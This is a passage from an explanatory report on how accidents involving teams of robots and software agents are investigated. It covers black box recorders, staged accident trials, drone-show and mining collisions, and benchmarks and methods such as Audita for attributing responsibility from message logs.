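The answer may also depend on an assumption about the physical world. On a wet floor, the vehicle might brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared and need 1.41 metres to stop, so an order sent half a second earlier would still come too late. Investigators should therefore try a range of plausible values and report which ones change the result.

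Winfield and colleagues propose why-because analysis, a more general form of this test that Ladkin and others developed for complex systems of people and machines. Investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, and draw a graph linking each fact to its causes. For each link, they ask whether the effect would still have occurred without the cause. For the junction accident, the graph would lead from the collision to vehicle 2's entry, then to the missing order at 04.500, then to whatever delayed the coordinator.

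The paper illustrates the method with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair in her flat and falls, but her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The robot's log shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and that it had asked out loud for help with the problem. There is no record of the fall. The cleaner tells the investigators that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors.

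Rose had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet. The graph shows that the bracelet sent its alarm to the robot through the same hub, so wearing it would not have helped. Working sensors would not have helped either, because the robot could not have passed on an alarm without the connection. The recommendations therefore begin with a backup means of communication. The researchers invented both the evidence and the answer, so the case only illustrates the method and is not a test of it.

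Investigators still have to choose the facts and judge the links themselves. Whether software can do some of this is a separate question.

### What the ethical black box records

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box in 2017 to give investigators better data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of a standard for it, covering social robots, which are designed to interact with people. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format.

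Under the draft, the black box stores one record about the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another about the contents of the box's own memory. The other records contain the robot's data and go into a ring buffer. Data flow only from the robot to the black box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour.

The robot's records can include motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, battery level, text commands and replies, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. But only the labels, times and checksum are required, so a recorder could follow the draft without storing any sensor readings. The checksum, like those in an MCAP file, doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

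The draft has no field for messages between robots. It can record a person's command to the robot and whether the robot had a Wi-Fi connection, but not which machine sent the robot an order or the order's number. Manufacturers could put this information in a field that the draft leaves free for their own use. If two manufacturers used different formats, investigators would have to decode each one before matching the messages.

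The following table shows how far the draft would help with the junction accident.

| What investigators need | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| The hold order, its sender and number | No field |
| The time at which the vehicle received it | No field |
| The vehicle's decision to brake | Optional field for the decision and its reason |
| The vehicle's speed | Optional wheel data, by default every 2 seconds |
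| The error of the vehicle's clock | Times from both the robot's clock and the recorder's clock |

The vehicle entered only 300 milliseconds after the hold was sent, so the whole interval could fall between two sets of wheel data. Storing both the robot's time and the recorder's time is a good idea because it shows whether their clocks disagree, but it doesn't show whether the recorder's clock agrees with those of other robots.

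An example in the draft accidentally shows why the order of records matters as well as their times. At 08:40:27.100, a user tells a robot to halt. Eight records later, the user tells it to run, but that record has the same time as the halt. Its record number places it between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, so the time is presumably a copying mistake. An investigator who sorted the records by time would think the user had cancelled the halt at once, when the robot had waited at least 10 seconds.

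Such recorders are still not compulsory for robots in general. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, calls for future standards to require black boxes that store a robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning from the minutes before an accident.

### Staged accidents

A research project called RoboTIPS staged accidents with volunteers to test the black box and the investigation process. Winfield describes the first case, which was staged in April 2022 and based on the story of Rose. Five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the victim, a neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the building manager. Only the man playing the victim knew the full story. Two colleagues from Oxford examined the scene, the robot and its data, and interviewed the others.

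They correctly worked out the role of the robot, a Pepper, from its data and from witnesses who were "not always reliable". Winfield did not publish the details at the time because the team wanted to stage the same accident again with new volunteers. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the team did this in July 2022 with five volunteers and two investigators, who were experts in accident investigation and robot safety. The investigators also identified the robot's role correctly.

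The team had earlier run the story online during the pandemic. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to imagine finding Rose on the floor, decide what to do and then give a witness statement. In this version, Rose has bruises on her legs that the robot could have caused. Webb and colleagues treat the black box data as another form of testimony, to be weighed alongside the human accounts.

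In June 2023, RoboTIPS held a mock investigation involving a girl and her toy robot dog. In the story, she had become too attached to the dog, and a software virus had changed its behaviour. The team did not act out the harm to the girl, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used testimony and the black box data to find out why the dog had misbehaved.

### The exoskeleton trial

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. An exoskeleton is a powered frame worn to help with lifting. In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker, wears one while his colleague Mike supervises. They argue, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and he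 says that the exoskeleton stopped him from protecting himself.

Student volunteers acted out the story in February 2024. Appolinaire Etoundi, who co-wrote the paper, played the manufacturer's representative. Carl Macrae, a professor who specialises in accident investigation, led the inquiry with Jack Hughes, and neither had seen the accident.

The black box stored 12 values once a second. Six came from muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and the other six were the position, turning force and temperature of each elbow joint. The muscle data were missing because of a fault on the day.

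All values in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, which the investigators took as clear evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. But the investigators later pointed out that zeros could also mean that the black box had failed. They suggested a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working.

The log was less helpful with the argument between the two men. It recorded no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at that time, which suggests that Paul may not have pushed Mike. But the log had only one reading a second, so it might have missed a quick shove, and without the muscle data the investigators couldn't be sure that he hadn't pushed him. They never established whether Mike was pushed or tripped.

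Only the witnesses could tell the investigators that the men had argued, that the manager had advised Paul to rest, and that Paul had started again before a new supervisor arrived. Two of the four recommendations came from this testimony. Colleagues should stay at a safe distance from the wearer, and a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. The other two concerned the machine, which should not freeze under load when the power fails and should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working.

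The investigators found the data hard to understand and wanted software that could plot or play them back. They also thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews, so they could ask better questions. But they saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. To address this, one investigator could take the first statements without having seen the log, and another could ask follow-up questions based on it.

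These trials show that investigators can use black box data together with testimony, and they revealed practical problems such as the missing heartbeat. They provide little evidence of how much the black box improves an investigation, because there were only a few cases, each with a small team, and no second team tried to solve the same case without the log. The investigators might have reached the same conclusions from testimony alone.

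The trials were not fully independent either. Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the framework the project was testing, and a co-founder of the exoskeleton's manufacturer co-wrote the paper. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that they can't repeat such a trial exactly, and that a real investigation would take weeks or months and involve more people.

Safety precautions also made the evidence less realistic. The team cut the power when the volunteer was not moving a box, so the log could not contain the movements of a real accident. The volunteers had no injuries to confuse their memories and no jobs or compensation at stake.

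Above all, each case involved a single robot. None of the investigators had to reconcile the clocks of several machines or find a message that one robot had sent and another had never received. A staged accident would be a good test of these tasks, because the organisers would know what had happened. They could set one vehicle's clock 400 milliseconds slow, delete some receipts and give the same accident to several teams, some with the message logs and some without. Comparing how many teams in each group reached the right answer would show how much the logs had helped.

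## What have records shown in real accidents with robot teams?

Accidents at drone shows and in mines have involved several machines at once, and often people nearby. The published reports give the causes, but most do not name the logs investigators used.

### The Orlando drone show

On the evening of 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched a holiday show of 500 drones from a small peninsula in Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Drones collided shortly after take-off. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

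The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the preparations for a show with 500 drones. About five drones did not accept the launch data, so staff worked on the Wi-Fi access points until all 500 appeared on the network, about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the software on the whole fleet, after which all but two drones showed green, and they removed those two.

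The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. Nobody had sent them the file with their final flight paths, and the centre of the show was slightly out of place. As the drones moved into their first picture, they changed position and height, and some collided.

A drone could evidently show green without having its final flight path. To catch this, each drone could send the ground station a fingerprint of its flight path file to compare with that of the correct file. For the 498 remaining drones, the fingerprints would total about 16 kilobytes.

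NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026. Two Orlando broadcasters summarised it, in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) and FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026). According to WDBO, the centre point in the software was about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths, several of which crossed during take-off. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which brought it about 18 metres closer to the spectators. NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the centre of the show over the launch site.

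Neither broadcaster mentions the unsent file. It may have been part of the same failure, for example if it contained paths for a corrected centre point, but the published accounts do not establish this. WDBO reports that when the show's centre was moved, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. That is also the number left after staff removed the two faulty drones. If the removed drones were the two that missed the update, their old positions can't have caused a collision, because they never took off. A logged delivery receipt from each drone would show which drones missed the update.

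The table shows where the main findings came from.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drones did not rise in even layers | Pilot's account and video of the show |
| The show was rotated by 7 degrees | The drones' logs, which Sky Elements reviewed |
| The drone that hit the boy climbed to 42 metres and later reached 106 km/h | Flight data |
| Nobody had sent the final flight paths | Not stated |
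| The virtual fence had the wrong setting | Not stated |
| The pilot thought it safer to let the show continue | Pilot's account |

The geofence, a virtual fence meant to keep drones away from the audience, had its buffer set to 5 metres. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The buffer is presumably the distance a drone may stray beyond its planned area before the fence takes effect, since NTSB considered the larger value less safe. A log could contain the 5-metre setting, but investigators needed the company's rules to know that it was wrong.

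Investigators also needed the pilot to explain his decisions. He watched the remaining drones directly and through their telemetry, and judged that pausing the show to bring them back would be more dangerous than letting it finish. The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows according to FOX 35, told investigators that another five or ten minutes, and one more run through his checklist, might have made the difference. A message log could show how little time passed between the last repairs and the launch, but not why he didn't ask for more time.

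NTSB did not travel to the scene. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the drones and sent their memory cards to NTSB's laboratory. Police recovered one more drone, and another five probably sank in the lake. Because each drone stored its own data, investigators did not have to rely on what had reached the ground station by radio. But Sky Elements, the company under investigation, handled most of the cards before NTSB did, and NTSB mentions no digital signatures or stored fingerprints that could show whether anyone had changed them. There is no sign that anyone did, and Sky Elements accepted findings against it.

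Even the number of drones that failed is unclear. FOX 35 reports that the pilot lost control of 43, but 43 drones were recovered and five were missing, for a total of 48. The ground station's log might resolve this if it shows when each drone left its path or stopped reporting.

Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the settings before launch. It now requires independent verification, two certified pilots at every show and signed checklists. The second check matters because a wrong centre point would be the same on the ground station and the drones, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal it. Someone has to compare the centre point with the actual launch site.

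### The water cart

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision at an open-pit mine. A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground.

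A water cart with a human driver was coming from the opposite direction. The driver did not know the truck was about to turn, and tried to avoid it too late. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not react in time either. The driver had minor injuries.

The truck had received its order, and the water cart had a display showing the truck's path, but WorkSafe WA found that the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A log might show that the path appeared on the display, but investigators would have to ask the driver whether he or she had looked at it and understood it. They would also have to visit the intersection, because a replay based on the control system's map would not show that the signs were missing.

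WorkSafe WA does not name any logs or give the date of the collision. The truck's assigned path and speed probably came from the control system. The regulator criticised how the mine managed road changes in that system, so it would also have been useful to know who released the new loop, when, and whether they told the drivers. A mine could record this as a message that every driver in the area must confirm before a truck may use the new road.

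### The trucks that had not lost contact

*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), describes a near miss in which staff misunderstood why two driverless trucks had stopped. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact and could not restart by themselves, so they sent two operators to recover the trucks manually. They also began to deactivate vehicles in the area.

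The trucks were still in contact, but had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact and the system kept a safety bubble around them. When staff deactivated the last of these vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

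The trucks' own logs might show only that they stopped and later resumed. To learn why, an investigator would also need the record of the vehicle that staff had just deactivated. Neither truck needed a new driving order, so someone who looked only for such an order would find nothing.

DMIRS does not specify which records showed that the trucks had stayed in contact. Staff believed at the time that contact had been lost, so investigators probably used data from the trucks or the network, not just staff statements.

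If the trucks were still sending status messages during the recovery, a screen could have shown "waiting for a nearby vehicle" instead of just "stopped", which might have helped. Lights on the trucks would have shown that they were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold, and not "suspended", but the operators didn't check the lights. Earlier communication problems may also have made the operators less alert to the danger. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states easy to recognise in the field.

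### The truck that reversed into an excavator

At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a driverless truck had moved into position near an excavator when communication failed. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. Communication returned while the operator was on the way back. The truck began to reverse and hit the excavator before the operator could move the boom out of the way. The collision damaged the excavator but injured nobody.

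The truck started moving only after the connection had returned, although the article describes the loss of communication as the cause. It was presumably finishing a manoeuvre it had begun before the failure. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the accident involved no equipment defects. Jason Hill, a representative of the mining union, called it a failure of safety systems. Both can be right, because a truck can work as designed while the mine's restart procedure leaves someone in its path.

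Australia's Mining Monthly does not mention any logs. The truck's log could show when the connection returned, when the truck began to reverse and which order it was following. Unless the operator carried a tracking device, investigators would need the operator's account, a witness or a camera to learn where he or she was at each of those moments.

The state's mines inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after a communication failure. A mine could check whether a new procedure works by comparing the time each truck moves off with the time a person confirmed that the area was clear.

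### The dispute over Christmas Creek

In February 2019, a driverless truck travelling at low speed hit a parked truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. Nobody was hurt. *Not so autonomous*, an article on the news site Mining.com, reports that the collision was believed to have followed a loss of the Wi-Fi coverage linking the truck to the control centre, but does not say who believed this. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the accident was not due to any failure of the company's autonomous haulage system.

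The two statements could both be true. Fortescue may not have counted the wireless network as part of the haulage system, or the network may have failed without causing the collision. Or the truck may have reacted to the loss of contact as designed, but that did not prevent the collision.

Investigators could test these explanations with the network's records and the truck's log. They would need to know when the truck last received a message, when it began to brake, and how far it was from the parked truck at each point. If it lost contact only after the impact, the outage did not cause the collision. If it lost contact well before the impact and kept driving, they would have to find out how it was supposed to react and whether it reacted that way.

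Fortescue announced a full investigation, but *Not so autonomous* includes no log data that would support either side. Gaines also said that the company's driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. That record may indicate how safe the trucks are in general, but it doesn't help explain this collision.

### The dozer and the unseen excavator

*Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2019), the most detailed of the mining reports, describes an accident at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. On 27 May 2019, three bulldozers were working semi-autonomously in an area about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, divided into 30 strips called slots. A trainee controlled all three from a trailer while an experienced operator supervised.

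An excavator with a human driver was working in the same area. After the meal break, the driver discussed the rest of the shift with the trainee and the trainer, but not where each dozer was. The driver thought all three dozers had moved to the southern part, but one was still working further north, in slot 16.

The control system could not have corrected this mistake because it had no information about the excavator's position. The excavator did not have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled the separate system it used for dispatch and for warnings at the edge of the area. Even a working boundary alarm would not have gone off, because the excavator stayed inside the area throughout the shift. A log of boundary crossings would have looked normal for the same reason.

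A pile of earth should have separated the excavator from the dozers, but there was none at slot 16. At about 1:40 p.m., ten minutes after starting work again, the excavator moved into the slot as the dozer reversed. The trainee had switched from watching another dozer to checking a third for a fault. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and hit it several more times as it kept moving toward its programmed position. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when the software detected that its tracks were slipping.

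The excavator driver called for help by radio, but other traffic blocked the call. By the time he had changed channels and reached the trainee, the dozer had stopped. A recording of the channel might include the failed call, but it would include the incomplete briefing only if the briefing took place over the radio.

The NSW Resources Regulator mentions photographs and witness statements. Its report also includes an image of the trainee's screen from just before the collision and gives some times to the second, so the investigators probably had recorded machine data or video as well. The regulator does not specify which systems recorded the image or the times. The investigators still needed witnesses, because only the driver could explain where he had thought the dozers were.

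The mine had considered collision avoidance before the accident but decided it was not reasonably practicable. Afterwards it fitted the excavator with equipment that shares the excavator's position with the dozers. A dozer that comes within 25 metres of the excavator now triggers an alert, and one within 20 metres stops. Everyone who enters the area must carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres. These measures add the excavator and its driver to the message system, so a log of the messages could also show how close they came to the dozers and who stopped the dozers.

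### Information that never arrived

In Orlando, information did not reach the robots. At Wilpinjong and in the water cart accident, a person either did not receive information or did not take it in.

Software can detect a missing file fairly easily because it knows which drones should have received it. It has no such list of what people should say in a conversation, so it could not have detected that the three people at Wilpinjong left out the dozers' positions. A mine could reduce this problem by having the excavator driver confirm a map of the active dozers before starting work, which would also leave a record of what the driver had been shown. But drivers who confirm the same map several times a day may stop reading it, so the record would not prove that they knew where the dozers were.

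### Machines that start again

At Goonyella and in the near miss that DMIRS describes, people approached machines that had stopped but could start again without a new order. VDA 5050 robots also keep their orders when they lose their connection. This lets work continue without delay when the connection drops for a few seconds, but it is dangerous when people use the interruption to walk up to the machine.

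A useful log would record why each machine stopped, what allowed it to start again and which order it resumed. Staff cannot tell from an entry reading only "stopped" whether the machine has switched off or is waiting for another vehicle to move.

A company could also require someone to release each machine after an interruption. Checking 50 trucks at 30 seconds each would take a supervisor 25 minutes. Staff may find this acceptable after a serious outage, but if interruptions happen several times a shift, they will be tempted to release all the trucks at once without checking. The rule could apply only to trucks with people nearby, but then the system has to know where the people are.

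### People outside the message system

In Orlando, at Goonyella and Wilpinjong, and in the DMIRS case, the machines apparently had no data on the exact position of the person in danger, so their messages could look normal until the accident. Investigators who started from the message log would first need to find out who else was there.

Tracking devices on people and their vehicles help, but the system also has to react safely when a device fails. In the DMIRS case, the system kept the trucks away from vehicles that had lost contact, and the danger arose when staff removed that protection. At Wilpinjong, by contrast, a faulty sensor left the excavator invisible, and the dozers carried on. A safer system would stop the robots around a vehicle when its signal is lost. It would also record who cancels the stop and whether they have checked that nobody is in the way.

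Spectators at a drone show can't all carry tracking devices, so the operator has to keep the drones away from them. In Orlando, this depended on the positions of the show and its virtual fence, and both were wrong. The drones' logs revealed the show's rotation only after the accident, but comparing the planned show area with a map of the audience could have revealed it before launch.

### Few cases, and not a random sample

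These accidents became public because someone was badly hurt, a regulator wanted to warn other companies, or journalists heard about them. If two warehouse vehicles collide and the company finds the cause in its logs, it has little reason to publish anything. The published cases may therefore include too many accidents that involved people or poor procedures, and too few that the logs explained completely. They also come only from drone shows and mines. Nobody can use them to estimate how often message logs lead investigators to the right cause.

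The length and purpose of a report also affect how much it includes about logs. The Western Australian notices are short warnings to the industry, so investigators may have used logs that the notices don't mention. The Wilpinjong investigation was meant to find causes and prevent similar accidents, not to collect evidence for a prosecution. The Australian report on the Docklands drone show is unusually detailed and gives the times of commands to the second.

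Companies rarely publish their logs, and none of the accounts of the Orlando and mining accidents reproduces the full logs of the machines involved. Outsiders therefore can't check whether investigators interpreted them correctly. A court case can make such evidence public, but the Orlando lawsuit may not. The boy's mother sued the city and Sky Elements, and FOX 35 reports that the parties have agreed on a confidential settlement, which a judge still has to approve.

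## Can software work out from the log who was responsible?

The investigators in the staged accidents read the logs, questioned witnesses and judged for themselves what had caused the harm. Researchers want software to help with attribution, the task of deciding which participants caused an outcome and through which acts or omissions.

Most of the measurements come from teams of software agents that work on tasks such as finding information on the web.

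### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs in which a team of software agents failed to answer a question. Three experts marked the responsible agent in each log and the step at which it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

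The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers and settled these by discussion, so the "correct" answers partly depend on judgement.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to the language model GPT-4o and tried three methods. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent correct, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Reading step by step worked best for finding the step with the mistake, but only 14.2 percent of the answers were right, barely better than the roughly 12 percent expected from guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none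 of the mistaken steps, and the log of a warehouse accident may be much longer, with thousands of messages.

The results were more useful when combined across many failures. For one team of agents that appeared in many of the logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A warehouse with hundreds of minor stoppages might use such software to decide which program to check first, even if it couldn't rely on the answer for any single stoppage.

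Who&When assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step, so there is always an earliest error. But robots in a team act at the same time, and investigators sometimes can't tell which of two events came first.

### Newer methods and their weaknesses

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer methods do better. *ASCon* (2026) describes a model trained for this task that found 81.58 percent of the faulty agents and 63.90 percent of the faulty steps in its main test, which did not use the Who&When logs. *StepFinder* (2026) reports more than three times the step accuracy of the step-by-step method on the harder Who&When logs. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model together with the software around it. On TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.16 percentage points at finding the responsible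 agent. But simply asking a language model who was responsible still gives poor results, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026).

Some models score well at identifying the cause of a failure because they have learned a shortcut. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failures that researchers created by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that failed as a result. The researchers therefore know the cause better than an expert who reads a log afterwards. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on these answers had learned to look for the point where the reasoning of one agent, ALFAgent, stopped. The trained models beat the language model GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after that point, the trained models lost up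 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

Software trained on simulated robot accidents could make the same mistake by learning how the simulator inserts faults. A buyer should ask for results on accidents from a source other than that simulator.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out failures that were nobody's fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent had not caused the failure. This makes sense if the aim is to find faulty steps, but such a test can't show whether the software would blame an agent that wasn't at fault. Other failures have more than one acceptable answer, as *DeFA* (2026) notes about some Who&When Pro cases.

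### Accidents without a single culprit

Suppose vehicle 9 hits a worker in a warehouse aisle. A "but-for" test, as in why-because analysis, checks whether the accident would still have happened without a given message. This test often works, but it can fail when several participants are involved.

In one version of the accident, the coordinator and a language-model planner each order vehicle 9 to speed up, and either order alone would have made it go too fast to stop in time. Removing just one of the orders would not have prevented the accident, so the but-for test clears both the coordinator and the planner. Software that has to name one culprit will pick one of them and clear the other.

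In another version, the coordinator and the planner both send the order, but a lock on the vehicle blocks the planner's. The two messages may look equally dangerous in the log, although only the coordinator's had any effect. The planner may have broken a rule by sending its order, but it did not cause this accident.

The cause may also be a failure to send a message. Suppose a sensor reports a person in the aisle, and a safety program fails to order a stop within the required two seconds. Software that looks for a faulty message will find none, and may wrongly identify the coordinator as responsible because it sent a normal driving order. Du and Chen found a similar problem in Who&When. In 58.7 percent of its logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others sent no message about the decisive error, and the experts named a different agent as responsible.

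### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern replace the choice between guilty and innocent with a number from 0 to 1:

Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Something that was not a cause has 0 responsibility.

If the coordinator and the planner both order vehicle 9 to speed up, the accident would depend on the planner's order only if the coordinator had not sent its own. That is one change, so k is 1 and the planner's degree is 1/2. The coordinator's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason. If a third program had sent the same order, two orders would have to be removed before the accident depended on the remaining one, so each program's degree would be 1/3.

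The degrees need not add up to 1, so an insurer can't use them directly to divide a bill. Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

The degree of responsibility also depends on how investigators model the event, so two experts could agree on every fact of a robot accident and still calculate different degrees. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If the model contains only the two throws, each child has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. But Suzy's degree is 1 only if investigators consider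 a case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock misses. If they rule that case out because Billy's aim was perfect, her degree goes back to 1/2.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that this method was better than a simple but-for test at predicting how people assign responsibility within a group. But each participant's degree of responsibility falls as more participants make the same mistake. If ten programs each send an order that would have been enough to cause the accident, each has a degree of only 1/10, even though its mistake is the same as if it had acted alone.

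Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, because blame depends on what someone knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10. In court, lawyers may also argue about what someone should have known, and a message log can't settle that.

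### How Audita assigns responsibility

Du and Chen's Audita (preprint, August 2026) combines degrees of responsibility with a tamper-evident record. Every participant signs its messages and cites in each one the earlier messages it acted on. If the coordinator sends vehicle 9 into the aisle because of a customer's order and a status report, its command cites both. The recorder rejects commands without citations. It also stores delivery receipts and seals the messages in a Merkle tree.

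The citations let investigators trace an instruction back to its source. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows agent B calling an outside service, but not that agent A gave B the task. In Audita, B's message would have to cite A's. But a citation is only the citing agent's own account, and a language model might cite a message that didn't influence its decision.

Each message also includes its intended effect, such as vehicle 9 driving at 2 metres a second. The software can later compare this with what the vehicle did.

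After an accident, the user defines the outcome as a condition that software can check. In the robot tests, one condition was that a person and a robot were less than half a metre apart. Audita follows the citations back from the robot's movement and collects the messages that led to it. It also checks whether anyone failed to send a message that their duties required.

It then removes commands whose effects never reached the accident. If a lock blocked the planner's order to speed up, the planner gets a degree of 0, however dangerous the order was.

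Audita gives each remaining message or omission a degree of responsibility, based on a later version of Halpern's definition of a cause. It looks for the smallest set of messages and omissions that would have to change together to prevent the accident, sometimes with other events held as they were. The degree is 1 divided by the total number of items changed and held fixed. If each of two orders was enough on its own to cause the accident, both have to be removed to prevent it, so each gets 1/2. A participant involved in several such sets gets the highest of its degrees.

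Audita replays the accident with the suspected cause removed, or with the missing stop added. It reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by at least a set amount. An exact replay requires the same model, software versions and random-number settings, and Audita must run the replays one at a time. If another company hosts the language model, the model's answers may vary, so Audita has to repeat the replay and give a statistical estimate.

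The verdict follows the law of negligence and covers four points:

- **Duty:** what was the participant required to do?
- **Breach:** did it fail to do this?
- **Causation:** did the failure contribute to the accident?
- **Harm:** how serious was the result?

The table applies this to an invented accident. The coordinator sends vehicle 9 into an aisle at a permitted speed. The planner orders the vehicle to go faster without the required review, but a lock blocks the order. A worker enters the aisle, the safety program does not send a stop command, and the vehicle breaks the worker's foot.

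| Participant | Duty | Breach | Degree | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Keep orders within the speed limit | No | 1 | Involved, but not at fault |
| Planner | Get a review before raising the speed | Yes | 0 | Broke a rule, but did not cause the injury |
| Safety program | Order a stop when a person enters | Yes | 1 | At fault |

The coordinator and the safety program both have a degree of 1, because either the absence of the coordinator's driving order or a timely stop by the safety program would have prevented the accident, so only their duties distinguish them. Audita also marks participants that passed on an order unchanged, so investigators can look further back for the mistake.

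### Tests on software agents

In their main comparison with other methods, Du and Chen used teams of software agents, not robots, to solve school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers calculated answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults and compared the degrees of responsibility each method assigned with the correct ones.

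The responsibility error is the sum of the differences between the share of responsibility each participant should get and the share the method gives it. If two participants should each get 1/2 and a method gives both of them 0, the error is 1. Audita had an average error of 0.159, and a language-model judge had 0.589. The strongest competitor, at 0.223, used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much difference each participant makes when added to different groups of the others.

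The judge was at a disadvantage because it could name only one culprit. In 138 of 145 failures, the correct answer under Du and Chen's rules included both a solver and the aggregator, which would have prevented the failure if it had carried out its duty. When Du and Chen removed the duty rules from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, so those rules account for more than half of its lead over the judge. With the smallest language model they tried, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

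### Tests on simulated robots

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 incidents involving robots in a simulated facility. The table shows the average responsibility error over 300 incidents of each type. The judge read the whole log at once, and the but-for method removed one message at a time.

| Situation | Audita | Language-model judge | But-for method |
|---|---|---|---|
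| Two commands, each sufficient | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Two commands, one blocked by a lock | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.667 |
| Command halted before it took effect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Required stop never sent | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Error passed down a chain of orders | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.000 | 0.303 | 0.433 |

The judge did well when a command had no effect. It made errors in cases involving shared causes, missing stops and chains of orders. The first two situations produce identical message texts, so a judge that reads only the text can't tell them apart, but Audita can because it checks what the vehicle did.

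Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using the same definition of responsibility as Audita, but with a program that shares no code with Audita's attribution software. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that Audita applies the definition correctly, but it doesn't show that accident investigators or a court would reach the same verdicts.

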